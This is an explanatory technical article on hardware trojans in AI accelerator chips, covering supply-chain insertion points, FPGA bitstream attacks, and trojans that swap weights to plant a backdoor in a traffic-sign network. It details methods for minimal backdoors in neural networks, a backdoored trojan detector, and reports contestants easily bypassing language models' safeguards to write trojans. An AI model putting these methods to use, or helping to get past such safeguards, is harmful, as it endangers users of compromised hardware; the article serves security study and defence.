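# Physical tampering with AI accelerator chips: malicious logic in TPUs, FPGAs and ASICs

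## AI accelerators and hardware trojans: what a reader needs to know first

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to do neural network arithmetic quickly. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made without the original designer's knowledge. Engineers first studied trojans in ordinary processors and encryption chips, and later in AI accelerators.

### One layer's path through the chip

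A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers that the network learned in training), adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function *f*. For a single output *y*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

Suppose the inputs are 2, 5 and 1 and the weights are 3, −1 and 4. The sum is 6 − 5 + 4 = 5. A common choice of *f* replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so the output is 5. A real layer computes hundreds or thousands of such outputs, which become the inputs of the next layer. A classifier is a network that sorts its inputs into categories. Its last layer gives each category a raw score, called a logit, and the network chooses the category with the highest logit.

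*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU) does this work. Google put the chip into its data centres in 2015 and has since replaced it with several newer versions, but the first is simple enough to follow from end to end.

The host, the server that houses the chip, copies the inputs into a 24 MiB memory on the chip. The weights are stored in 8 GiB of memory outside the chip and enter through a short queue, in tiles of 65,536 weights. Inputs and weights meet in the matrix unit, a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running sum. The weights load from the top and stay in place while the inputs move in from the left, and the partial sums pass from cell to cell without going back to memory. Engineers call such a grid a systolic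 array. Below it, a bank of 32-bit accumulators collects 256 sums in every clock cycle. If a layer is too big for one tile, the chip works through several tiles and the accumulators add up the parts. Another unit then applies the nonlinear function and writes the results back to the on-chip memory for the next layer. After the last layer, the results return to the host.

Control logic, which directs the chip's operations, takes up only 2% of this chip's area, compared with 30% for computation and 37% for data buffers. Much of the design effort goes into keeping data close to the arithmetic circuits, because moving it takes a lot of energy. According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), moving a byte can use more energy than computing with it in many modern workloads.

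The path that data takes through a TPU has changed less than the sizes of the chip's parts. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes the same sequence for recent chips, in which parameters and data come out of high-bandwidth memory, pass through a grid of multiply-and-add units, and leave through a queue that the host reads. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) presented the eighth generation in April 2026. The training version, TPU 8t, has 216 GB of high-bandwidth memory, and the version for serving finished models, TPU 8i, has 288 GB.

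Designers also save energy through quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that hardware can process them faster. Training usually needs finely graded numbers, but a trained model often works well enough with 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 different values. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying 8-bit integers can take up to six times less energy and chip area than multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. The TPU 8t can work with 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible patterns. Gupta and Mugazambi say this format doubles the matrix unit's throughput. Quantisation also matters for tampering, because each bit of a short number carries a large share of its value.

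### Fixed circuits and reloadable ones

TPUs are a family of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), whose circuitry can't be changed after manufacture. A user can load a different model or send different instructions to a TPU, which changes the numbers passing through its logic gates but not the gates themselves. Graphics processors (GPUs), which also run much AI, have fixed circuitry too, though they run a much wider range of programs.

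An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, leaves the factory as a large grid of logic with no set function. A file called the bitstream then configures the grid as a particular circuit. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021), a study of FPGA encryption, compares the bitstream to the binary code of a program. In the most common type of FPGA, the bitstream is stored in a separate memory chip, and the FPGA loads it each time the power comes on.

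*SIRA* (2025) compares two ways of building an accelerator on an FPGA. One is a general array of multiply-and-add units, much like the TPU's, that can run many networks. The other gives each layer of one particular network its own circuitry, and data streams from layer to layer. This second design needs a new bitstream whenever the network changes, which gives someone another chance to alter the file.

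When an attacker can act depends on whether the chip's circuitry is fixed, as in an ASIC, or reloadable, as in an FPGA. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attack methods with an entry for each case. In *ASIC With Malicious Functionality*, the attacker needs access to the chip's development process. In *Design for FPGA Maliciously Altered*, the attacker adds a function to the FPGA's program and then causes the configuration memory to reload, which can happen long after the chip has left the factory. MITRE rates both attacks as low in likelihood and high in typical severity.

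Reloading also helps the defender, because an owner who finds a malicious bitstream can load a clean one, whereas a trojan in an ASIC stays until someone replaces the chip. But an FPGA also has fixed silicon underneath its reloadable circuit, and a trojan could be there as well. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), lists nine threats to FPGA systems. In one, an adversary swaps the configuration file on the target. In another, an adversary modifies the FPGA family while its maker is still designing it. The agency leaves the second out of its lowest assurance level, which covers the attacks that need the fewest resources for what they achieve.

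Islam, Tabassum and colleagues found in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that research on accelerator security has concentrated on popular accelerators, especially GPUs, with little work on TPUs or the newer ASICs for language models. Engineers therefore mostly infer what they know about tampering with a TPU from research on similar chips.

### Trigger and payload

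Engineers describe a hardware trojan by its trigger, the condition that switches it on, and its payload, what it does once switched on. Pan and Mishra give the textbook example in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*. Three extra logic gates form the trigger. Their combined output is normally 0 and becomes 1 only when certain signals elsewhere in the circuit take on a rare combination of values. That output feeds a fourth gate, an XOR, placed on one of the original wires. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, so it leaves the wire's signal unchanged while the trigger is 0 and flips it, turning 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, when the trigger is 1.

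Suppose that XOR sits in the small sum from before, on the wire that carries the top bit of the first weight. In the usual 8-bit format, this bit marks a number as negative. Inverting it turns the weight 3 into −125, the sum drops from 5 to −251, and the nonlinear function makes the output 0. The network's final answer may still not change, because the logits depend on many such sums. Experiments are needed to measure how much damage an error does.

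A trojan stays hidden because its trigger is rare. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that fires on one of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of *n* inputs. If the inputs were random, a trigger on 32 of them would fire about once in 4.3 billion clock cycles, or about every six seconds at the first TPU's 700 MHz. With 64 inputs, the average wait would be more than 800 years. Signals in a working chip are far from random, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a trigger becomes rarer as it depends on more inputs.

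A trigger can also be a counter that runs for a set time, a particular sequence of inputs, or an analogue quantity. The division into trigger and payload fits some trojans less well than others. For example, someone could thin a wire so that it fails under heavy use. This change has no separate trigger circuit. It is present from the first day, and its effect grows with use.

Payloads fall into three kinds, depending on whether they attack integrity, availability or confidentiality, the properties security engineers usually try to protect. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of each.

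- **Wrong results.** The trojan flips bits or reroutes signals, and the accelerator produces a false output. A picture of a mountain comes back with the label "cat".
- **Denial of service.** The trojan slows the accelerator, stops it or drains its battery. In a self-driving car, an answer that arrives too late can do as much harm as a false one.
- **Leaked data.** The trojan opens a hidden channel to the outside. What leaks may be a user's input, such as a medical record, or the model's weights, which may have cost their owner a great deal to produce.

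A trojan that leaks data needs hardly more circuitry than the XOR example. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* shows one in which the trigger controls a multiplexer, a switch that selects one of two signals. The switch normally sends the expected signal to an output of the circuit, but once the trigger fires, it sends secret data instead. An encryption key of 128 or 256 bits could leak quickly this way. A neural network is much larger. Even the models Google ran on its first TPU had 5 to 100 million weights, so stealing one would take either a fast channel or a long time.

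### From design file to data centre

Designers first write code that describes a chip's behaviour in a hardware description language. For common parts, they buy ready-made circuit designs, called IP cores, from other companies. Design software translates the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. More software turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric plan of the chip. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then reproduces the layout in silicon. The chip is tested, packaged and shipped, and then runs for years in a server or a device.

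Several companies usually share the work of designing and making an AI accelerator. Google designs the TPU, but the foundry TSMC apparently makes at least the computing parts of the eighth generation, according to heise online's April 2026 article *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

"Physical access" to a chip can mean access at any of these points. A person who edits a netlist on an office computer never touches silicon, but the foundry will build the edit into every copy of the chip. The NSA takes a similarly wide view in a catalogue of threats, one of two reports on ASICs that it added to its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* in August 2026. Jamison (2026), in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*, counted 18 categories of compromise in the catalogue, including design requirements, IT systems, design software and third-party IP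 cores. The chip company Rambus, in its own summary of the guidance, also listed wafer manufacturing, test, packaging, delivery and user documentation. The people who can reach the chip, and the changes they could make, differ a good deal from stage to stage.

The stage at which a trojan is inserted also determines what an inspector can compare the chip with. Many detection methods rely on a golden reference, a chip or design known to be clean. If a foundry adds gates, the designer still has the original layout, and an inspector can in principle check the chip against it. If the trojan came in with a purchased IP core, the netlist, layout and finished chip all contain it, so comparing them won't reveal it. A buyer who has only the finished chip may have no reference at all.

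### Induced faults and model backdoors

An attacker can also make an untampered accelerator produce errors, using methods that Lee and colleagues collect. Briefly disturbing the power supply or the clock leaves circuits too little time to finish a calculation. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses can flip bits. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and needs no physical contact with the memory. The resulting errors, such as a weight changing sign or a wrong sum, can look just like those caused by a trojan. But induced faults add no circuitry, so an inspector who took the chip apart would find it built as designed. The attacker also has to create the disturbance each time, while a trojan is built into the chip and needs only its trigger.

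Shared FPGAs are a borderline case. Cloud companies can let several customers use one FPGA, and Lee and colleagues cite attacks in which one customer uses a circuit to spy on or disturb another's accelerator. The attacker loads malicious circuitry onto the shared chip but does not alter the victim's design.

A backdoored model is another kind of tampering, in which the malicious behaviour comes from the model's weights. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives a false answer when the input contains a secret pattern, called a trigger. Pan and Mishra point out that model backdoors and hardware trojans both have a rare trigger and a small payload, behave normally the rest of the time, and are likely to be planted by a rogue employee or outside supplier. The main difference they see is that a model backdoor mostly aims to cause wrong predictions, while a hardware trojan can also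 leak data or shut the device down.

A backdoor in a model's weights is copied with the model to any new chip, whereas a hardware trojan stays in the original chip and can affect whichever model runs there next. Even a careful check of the weights file cannot reveal the trojan.

A backdoor in a neural network can help a hardware trojan escape detection, as Pan and Mishra showed in an experiment on software that searches circuit designs for trojans. Their detector, a neural network, classified 98.5% of normal samples correctly. They then built a backdoored version that misclassified up to 100% of the circuits carrying the attacker's mark.

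## Who can alter the chip, and at what stage

A chip is easiest to alter while its design is still a set of files. It becomes harder to alter at each later step, at least until it reaches its user. An FPGA then becomes easy to change again, unlike an ASIC.

### Designers and IP-core vendors

An engineer on the design team needs no special equipment to add a trojan, and the design software places the extra gates like any others. The main obstacles are code review by colleagues and records of who changed what. A company that sells IP cores can avoid its customers' reviews by delivering the core in a form they can't easily read, and one core may end up in several companies' chips. *Evil from Within*, by Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, points out that an accelerator may itself be a bought-in core. The paper also counts anyone who intercepts design files between companies as a possible attacker,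 and argues that a single rogue participant is often enough.

These people usually lack knowledge of the model. Companies design accelerators such as Google's TPU to run many networks, and the network that an attacker would most like to corrupt may not exist yet when the chip goes into production. An attacker can crash the chip or spoil its arithmetic without knowing the network, but has to know its weights to make it give one chosen wrong answer. Warnecke and colleagues therefore built a trojan that does nothing until someone loads it with instructions for a particular model. It was later used to make a traffic-sign system misread stop signs. Whoever loads the instructions needs access to a device in use, perhaps during a car's routine inspection or over a network, and also has to extract the model from it. The two jobs could fall to different people. Warnecke and colleagues consider this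 realistic for states and multinational corporations, which could put the trojan in every car and activate it in only a few.

Writing a trojan may take less skill than it used to. New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, tested this in a student contest, the AI Hardware Attack Challenge. Over two years, teams used generative AI to add exploitable flaws to open-source designs, including processors and encryption circuits, then demonstrated attacks on them. Jason Blocklove, Hammond Pearce and Ramesh Karri reported the results in *Lowering the Bar*, which NYU Tandon's *Hammond Pearce* page summarises. Two entries came from undergraduates who knew very little about chip design or security, yet standard scoring systems rated the flaws in both as medium to high severity. The most effective entries came from teams whose automated tools chose a place in the code, wrote the trojan and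 inserted it with little human help. Participants found the language models' safeguards fairly easy to bypass.

The contest made the task easier by giving every team readable source code, which an outsider would not have for a commercial chip. An early set of rules, in *CSAW Competition*, also let teams demonstrate a flaw in simulation, though it gave extra points to flaws that escaped security scanners and functional tests. The designs the organisers named were not AI accelerators.

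Experts still had an advantage. The final of the 2025 CSAW contest used OpenTitan, an open-source design for the part of a device that other components rely on for security, and the altered version still had to pass the standard tests. RPI's *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025) describes how one team divided the work between students and language models. The students read the documentation and code themselves, looking for secrets and alarm signals, and decided where a weakness might be. Language models then drafted tests and small bug templates, which the students checked by hand. The team found four exploitable bugs and came third.

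Language models have become much better at programming since these contests, so a novice could probably do more now than the results suggest. In a related 2026 contest at IEEE HOST, a hardware security conference, each team's AI system must make all the trojans. If trojans become this easy to write, the main constraint on attackers will be access to the design files.

### Design software

Several programs turn an engineer's code into a layout, and anyone who can alter one of those programs can alter circuits without touching the code. That could be an employee of the company that makes the program, a contributor to an open-source tool, or someone who breaks into the system that distributes updates. One change could affect every chip design the program processes, at every company that uses it.

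An attacker who tampers with design tools has to write a trojan for designs they have never seen. Crude sabotage might work on many circuits, but to make a precise change, the attacker needs a way to find the right place in each one. Compilers that build an FPGA accelerator around one network are an exception, because they take the trained network as input. Researchers have demonstrated a trojan that enters through one such compiler, the open-source FINN.

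Attackers have already used this route against ordinary AI software. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a case from late 2022 in which someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. The standard installer downloaded the malicious package instead of the real component, and it collected usernames and files from the machines it reached. The attack stole data and did not alter circuits, but chip designers also depend on layers of software they did not write.

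Language models that write hardware code are a newer tool of this kind. They learn from large collections of code, so someone who slips in malicious examples may be able to make a model write flawed circuits for honest engineers. *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) examines backdoor attacks on these models.

### The foundry

A foundry receives a chip's layout as geometric shapes, not readable code. An employee who wanted to add a trojan would first have to find the relevant gates among the billions on a large chip and work out what they do. They would then need free space near the right signals, room for the new wires, and enough slack in the timing that the chip still runs at full speed. This takes an experienced chip designer with professional layout software. The change also has to be made after the layout arrives and before the foundry makes the masks, the patterned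 plates used to print each layer of the chip.

Every wafer printed from an altered set of masks carries the trojan, so one act can affect an entire production run. Tampering with only some of the chips would take a second set of masks, which costs millions of dollars for the most advanced chips. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and Pagliarini, 2025) describes an organised contest between a team that inserted trojans into layouts and teams that tried to protect those layouts.

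### Editing a finished die

Once a chip has been fabricated, nobody has a practical way to add a block of new logic to it, but small-scale rewiring is still possible with a focused ion beam. This machine steers a narrow beam of charged atoms, usually gallium, across the die (the bare piece of silicon inside the package). The beam can cut a wire by wearing it away or, with a suitable gas in the chamber, join two wires by depositing metal. Chip companies use the technique to try out a repair on a few prototypes before they pay for new masks.

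An attacker could use the beam to disconnect a signal, for example, or to hold a wire permanently at 0. The textbook trojan, with three gates for a trigger and an XOR for a payload, would be much harder to make, because the beam can add connections but not transistors. The attacker would need four unused gates of suitable types close to the right wires. Designers often leave spare gates around a chip for late repairs, but they place them for their own convenience. Each extra connection also increases the risk of ruining the chip.

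The machine typically costs a million dollars or more, though some laboratories rent out time on theirs. To find a wire, the operator needs the chip's layout or has to reconstruct part of it. They also have to open the package without damaging its contents. Large processors usually sit face down in their packages, so the operator has to thin the silicon and work from the back. An accelerator that shares its package with stacks of memory is even harder to edit. Even if each edit took only a day, editing 1,000 chips on one machine would take nearly three years. An attacker might do this to one very valuable chip, but probably not to all the chips in a data centre.

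### Interception in transit

Couriers, customs officers, distributors and warehouse staff all handle finished hardware, and an intelligence agency may be able to recruit them or take their place. Leaked documents describe agencies doing this with network equipment. The attacker usually has a few days at most before someone notices the delivery is late, and has to return the box looking untouched.

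An attacker who intercepts a shipment can handle the chip but gains no new way to change its silicon. In the time available, they could add a part to the circuit board, alter the software stored on the board or load a different bitstream onto an FPGA. To get a trojan into an ASIC, they would have to swap in a chip that someone had already tampered with at an earlier stage or edited with an ion beam. One interception affects only the hardware in that shipment, from a single board to a few racks.

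An attacker who intercepts a shipment can choose the victim because the parcel shows the recipient's address, whereas a foundry employee usually can't tell which customer will get a particular chip.

### Reloading a deployed FPGA

Technicians can't change an ASIC's circuits once it is in a working server. With most FPGAs, they can reach the memory chip that holds the bitstream, and so can a repair workshop, a thief or the device's user. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, found that researchers usually obtain a bitstream by reading the memory chip or by tapping the wires between it and the FPGA. They regard this as a preliminary step and give it little attention in their papers.

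If the FPGA will accept any file, an attacker can replace the whole design without understanding the old one. Hiding a trojan inside the existing accelerator takes more work, because the attacker first has to recover the circuit from a format that manufacturers do not publish, identifying the logic elements and then tracing the connections between them. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge* (2026), the latest edition of the NYU contest, asks students to do this with AI. Given the bitstream of a small teaching board, basic documentation and a set of tests, they have to recover the design and add a trojan written entirely by AI. The qualifying round lasts two weeks and the final 24 hours. These are contest rules rather than results, but they suggest how much the organisers think a student team can attempt.

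FPGA manufacturers offer encryption, which stops outsiders from reading the bitstream, and authentication, which makes the chip reject any bitstream its owner has not approved. To load new circuitry, an attacker has to get past whichever of these the owner has switched on.

In 2020 Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar defeated both the bitstream encryption and the authentication on the 7-series chips of Xilinx, then the largest FPGA maker and now part of AMD. The FPGA holds the secret key and decrypts its own bitstream. *The Unpatchable Silicon* describes how an altered file could make the chip leave a decrypted 32-bit fragment in a register that outsiders can read. By repeating this, the researchers recovered the complete bitstream of one chip in 3 hours and 42 minutes. The key for checking authenticity was inside the encrypted file, so they could also produce altered bitstreams that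 the chip accepted as genuine.

The attack became known as Starbleed. Earlier attacks on the same encryption had needed laboratory equipment, such as an oscilloscope that took five billion samples a second or an infrared light source aimed at the back of the silicon. Starbleed needed only a connection to the port used to configure the chip. If a networked microcontroller runs that port, an attacker might be able to carry out the attack remotely. Paar said in a statement published by CASA, a security research centre in Bochum, that the attack required detailed knowledge.

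The researchers reported the flaw to Xilinx in September 2019. The company confirmed it the next day and said that only a change to the silicon could remove it. The 7-series accounted for about 35% of Xilinx's revenue around that time. FPGAs can stay in service for decades, so many vulnerable chips are probably still in use.

The next families, UltraScale and UltraScale+, were immune to Starbleed but had a different flaw. In *JustSTART* (2024), Ender, Hahn and colleagues found it by fuzzing, which means sending a system many slightly different inputs and watching for unexpected reactions. In one run they sent 32,768 bitstreams with invalid signatures to an UltraScale+ chip over 17 hours, and two of them started the chip. An attacker can use this flaw to load an unencrypted design that contains a trojan. A setting that restricts the chip to encrypted files prevents this, but a permanent setting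 that restricts it to signed files does not. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) likewise lists devices that use signatures without enforcing encryption as vulnerable.

Relying on signatures alone had been reasonable. The owner of an open-source design does not need to keep it secret, and Ender and colleagues note that a US Department of Defense report recommended only authentication against an adversary who swaps the bitstream. They now advise owners to enforce both authentication and encryption. Their attempts to extend the attack to encrypted bitstreams failed.

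Reading the encryption key out of an UltraScale chip requires a laboratory. *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* describes how researchers did it in 2018 by pointing a laser at the back of the chip. They needed only one measurement, and the chip's defences were inactive because the power was off. With the key, an attacker could decrypt the design and, if encryption were the only protection, encrypt an altered one. If the owner also enforced signatures, the attacker would still need to forge one, and the signing key is not on the chip.

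AMD continues to receive reports of new attacks on its older chips. *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks ("Chypnosis") on FPGAs*, which AMD published in September 2025, explains how an attacker can cut the supply voltage so quickly that a 7-series chip freezes with its data intact, leaving the attacker time to read it. When AMD revised the notice that December, it was still investigating whether UltraScale, UltraScale+ and its newer Versal chips had the same weakness. A year after the first notice, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) reported that a researcher had read decrypted bitstream data through the back of a 7-series chip. The attack works only against systems that decrypt in the reloadable circuitry, and it needs specialised equipment and a bare die. AMD advises keeping the hardware locked up, because it does not promise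 to keep a bitstream secret from someone who has the chip.

Newer products also have flaws. AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* describes a medium-severity one in the loader firmware, which did not check whether a processor was allowed to access the memory named in its request, though firmware can be changed after sale. In early 2026, AMD announced another line, Kintex UltraScale+ Gen 2, with bitstream encryption, authentication and updated cryptography (NCN Online, 2026). AMD plans to sell it until at least 2045, so researchers will have many years to look for flaws in the silicon. Nearly all of this work concerns one manufacturer's chips, so it provides little evidence about whether its rivals' chips are safer.

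How easily someone can alter an AI accelerator on an FPGA depends largely on how the owner set up the chip. On an UltraScale+ board without enforced encryption, someone with access to the memory chip can install new circuitry using ordinary electronics. With both protections enforced, the published attacks either fail or require a laboratory. An attack normally affects only one board, but an attacker who gains control of a remote update system could reach every device that accepts its updates.

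### Devices on the board or memory bus

Someone who can't alter the chip may still be able to alter the data it receives. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a processor and its memory and passes signals through. Researchers have used interposers to read data, and in principle one could also change it. If an interposer replaced a few weights on their way to the accelerator, the chip would work normally but use the altered weights, and inspecting the silicon would not reveal the tampering.

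Building an interposer takes a good electronics engineer and much cheaper equipment than an ion beam. Altering signals is harder than recording them, because the interposer has to recognise the right data and substitute its own without disrupting the memory's timing. Each interposer affects only one board, and anyone who opens the case and knows what should be there can see it. Encrypted memory would make it much harder to change a weight to a chosen value.

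How well an interposer (a device inserted between two components) works depends on where the accelerator stores its weights. Google's first TPU stored them in memory chips outside the processor, where an interposer could in principle fit. Recent TPUs have high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor, so a device on the board can't get between the two. It could still sit on the connection to the host, which carries the model and its inputs.

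The table compares the stages. The numbers of chips are rough, since they depend on the size of a production run or a delivery.

| Stage | Who has access | Chips affected by one act | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design or IP core | Design engineers, IP-core vendors, interceptors of design files | Every copy of the chip; for an IP core, possibly several products | Code review; the attacker rarely knows which model will run |
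| Design software | Tool makers, open-source contributors, intruders in update systems | Potentially every design that passes through the tool | The trojan has to work in unfamiliar designs |
| Foundry | Staff who handle layouts and masks | A whole production run | Little free space; the attacker has to decipher the layout |
| Finished die | Anyone with the chip, an ion-beam machine and a skilled operator | One | A few cuts and joins; no new transistors; high risk of damage |
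| Transit | Couriers, customs, distributors, intelligence agencies | One shipment | Little time; an altered ASIC has to come from an earlier stage |
| Deployed FPGA | Technicians, repairers, thieves, users, sometimes remote intruders | One board, or many through remote updates | Enforced encryption and authentication |
| Board or memory bus | Anyone who can open the machine | One board | Visible on inspection; can't reach memory inside the chip's package |

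## How added logic makes a network give wrong answers

In 2018, researchers began to ask whether extra circuitry could make a neural network give a wrong answer on demand. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) describes a company that designs a chip with a trained network permanently built in and sends the design to a foundry. An attacker at the foundry can read every weight from the design but can't see the pictures the company used to train and test the network. The attacker picks one picture and wants the chip to get only that one wrong.

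The attack changes a single layer, called the target layer. Each neuron in a layer computes one weighted sum, like the *y* of the earlier example. When the chosen picture enters the network, the layer before the target layer produces a particular list of numbers. The trojan's trigger circuit detects that list, and the payload then changes the outputs of a few neurons in the target layer. To keep the trojan small, the attacker searches for the neurons that most affect the final answer and changes as few of them as possible. Clements and Lao adapted this search from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, but they altered numbers in the middle of the network instead of pixels.

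The attack was tested on two seven-layer networks. One read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, with more than 99% accuracy. The other sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories with more than 80% accuracy. In the fifth layer of the digit network, changing an average of 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons, or about two, produced a wrong answer. Producing a chosen wrong digit took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. The paper's abstract links the 0.03% figure to a chosen wrong digit, but the detailed results give it for any wrong digit, which is an easier task. Layers nearer the output generally needed fewer changes, and in the last layer changing about two of the ten neurons was enough to produce a chosen digit. The attack succeeded on at least 95% of the chosen pictures in every layer, and the networks' answers to ordinary test pictures never changed.

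Clements and Lao tested the attacks only in software, using TensorFlow, a program for building neural networks. They sketched the trojan circuits but did not make any. Even when a trojan alters only two neurons, its trigger has to recognise a list of up to thousands of numbers, and they did not measure how much circuitry that would take. Each trojan responds to only one picture, and another photograph of the same object would probably produce a list too different to set it off. The attacker also needs a chip with the weights already built in, which rules out accelerators that run whatever network a customer loads.

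Interfering with a chip's arithmetic can easily spoil its answers, but an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer needs finer control. Logic locking is a protective technique in which a chip works properly only when it receives a secret key. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) examined whether an attacker could pick a wrong key that would push an image classifier towards a chosen wrong answer. The keys that the researchers found raised the chance of that answer by only 1.15% on average.

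### Swapping a few weights inside the accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues get this control by making a backdoored copy of the network, finding which weights differ from the original, and having the trojan substitute only those weights inside the accelerator. The model stored outside the chip never changes, so neither a cryptographic check of the file nor a backdoor scan finds anything wrong.

The chip is usually made before the model, so the trojan starts with empty storage for replacement weights and a list of memory addresses, both of which someone fills in later. The trojan identifies weights by address because the accelerator receives them in batches that aren't labeled by network or layer. Once programmed, it compares the address of each incoming batch with the list. If it finds a match, it substitutes the stored weights as the batch enters the chip's buffer, before any arithmetic begins.

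A small store makes for a small trojan, so the attacker wants a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. Write θ for the original weights, δ for the changes to them, *x* for a picture of a stop sign and *x* + *T* for the same picture with the trigger pattern added. The task is then:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ such that *f*(*x*; θ + δ) = "stop" and *f*(*x* + *T*; θ + δ) = "right of way"

The symbol ‖δ‖₀ stands for the number of weights that change at all. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. Warnecke and colleagues instead retrained the network's last layer, using a score that penalises both wrong answers and changes to the weights:

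score = error on plain signs + error on signs with the pattern + λ × size of the changes

The number λ sets how heavily retraining penalizes changes to the weights, but the way the penalty measures their size matters most. An L0 penalty counts the changed weights and ignores how far each one moves. An L1 penalty adds up the distances, so it discourages large changes as well as numerous ones. After retraining, the researchers put the changes into the original network one at a time, largest first, until the pattern worked on 90% of pictures. Thirty photographs of stop signs, taken around their own city, were enough for this, so they didn't need the network's original training data.

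When the researchers quantised the network to 8 bits, as the accelerator requires, the number of weights changed under the L0 penalty rose from two to 43,739. Before quantisation, L0 had seemed the better choice because, with a pattern that covered 6.25% of the picture, it needed only two changes, compared with seven for L1 and 60 for an earlier method by other researchers.

Quantisation spreads the 256 available values evenly between the smallest weight and the largest. If the weights run from −1 to 1, the values are about 0.008 apart, and the chip stores a weight of 0.5 as 64 steps above zero. If the backdoor then raises a single weight to 3, the same 256 values must cover −1 to 3, so they are about 0.016 apart, and the unchanged weight of 0.5 is stored as 32 steps above zero. One large change therefore alters nearly every stored number, and the trojan would have to replace them all. L0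 tends to produce such large changes because it penalises a huge change no more than a tiny one. L1 kept its seven changes small enough to leave the range alone, so only seven stored numbers changed.

The table gives the number of changed weights for patterns of different sizes.

| Share of picture covered by the pattern | Earlier method | L0 before quantisation | L0 after quantisation | L1 before and after |
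|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,339 | 139 | 43,739 | 617 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 | 43,739 | 80 |
| 4% | 87 | 3 | 43,739 | 63 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 2 | 43,739 | 7 |

A larger pattern makes the trojan smaller, but people are more likely to notice a larger sticker on a road sign. The number of weights an attacker has to replace also depends on the network, and the network's size is a poor guide to it. With the 2.25% pattern under L1, the main traffic-sign network needed 80 changes, while three others needed between 499 and 654. A face-recognition network with 2,622 possible answers needed only five, with a pattern covering 7% of the picture.

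Owners also update their models. To test the effect of an update, the researchers trained three of the networks a little further and then inserted the backdoors. The pattern still worked on 79 to 92% of pictures on average.

### The test on a traffic-sign reader

Warnecke and colleagues put the trojan into a commercial accelerator, the deep learning processing unit that Xilinx sells as an IP core, and ran it on a Xilinx FPGA board. Theirs is one of the few attacks of this kind run on real hardware. The network classified German traffic signs, and the trojan was meant to make it classify "stop" as "right of way" whenever a 50-by-50-pixel square pattern appeared in a 200-by-200-pixel picture.

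Seven replacement weights were enough for a 90% success rate before quantisation, but the backdoor worked less well on the chip, so the researchers gradually raised the number to 100. Success levelled off near 83% after about 40 replacements. They chose 30, which made the network classify 78.15% of the marked stop signs as "right of way". The test used stored pictures, without the changes in light, angle and distance that a camera on a moving car would add.

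The trojan could not be detected from the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Quantisation alone had lowered that accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, and it stayed around 94% with the trojan active. The trojan made the accelerator's circuitry 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles, so answers took as long as before. It replaced weights in lines of 16 bytes, so 30 replacements needed at most 480 bytes of storage.

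The 30 weights are a far smaller share of the model's parameters than the 0.069% that Warnecke and colleagues report, because the whole network has millions of weights. They seem to have counted only the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights, nearly all of which changed in the L0 experiment, and 30 is 0.069% of 43,739.

*FINN-Tro* (2026) describes another trojan that ran on a real board. It also tampers with the last layer, but it lowers accuracy whenever a counter triggers it. The paper leaves triggering by a pattern in the input to future work.

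### Would the same attack work in a TPU?

Warnecke and colleagues write that their attack "carries easily over to ASICs" and give Google's TPU as an example because its architecture resembles the Xilinx accelerator's. They did not test this, and no published experiment has shown weight swapping in a TPU.

The first TPU has the features that the attack relies on. Its weights arrive from outside the chip, so a trojan on the path to the matrix unit could replace them before the arithmetic starts. The chip uses 8-bit numbers, as the Xilinx accelerator does, and runs whatever network the host sends. Space would hardly be a problem, since 480 bytes is a tiny fraction of the 24 MiB of on-chip memory.

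Programming the trojan would be harder on an ASIC. On the FPGA, the researchers loaded the replacement weights by updating the bitstream and built no other way to load them. An ASIC has no bitstream, so the trojan would need rewritable memory and a hidden way for the attacker to reach it, and both would add circuitry that the 0.24% does not include. The attacker would also need a route to the chip through the server's software. That kind of access is probably much easier to get to a car in a workshop than to a machine in one of Google's data centres.

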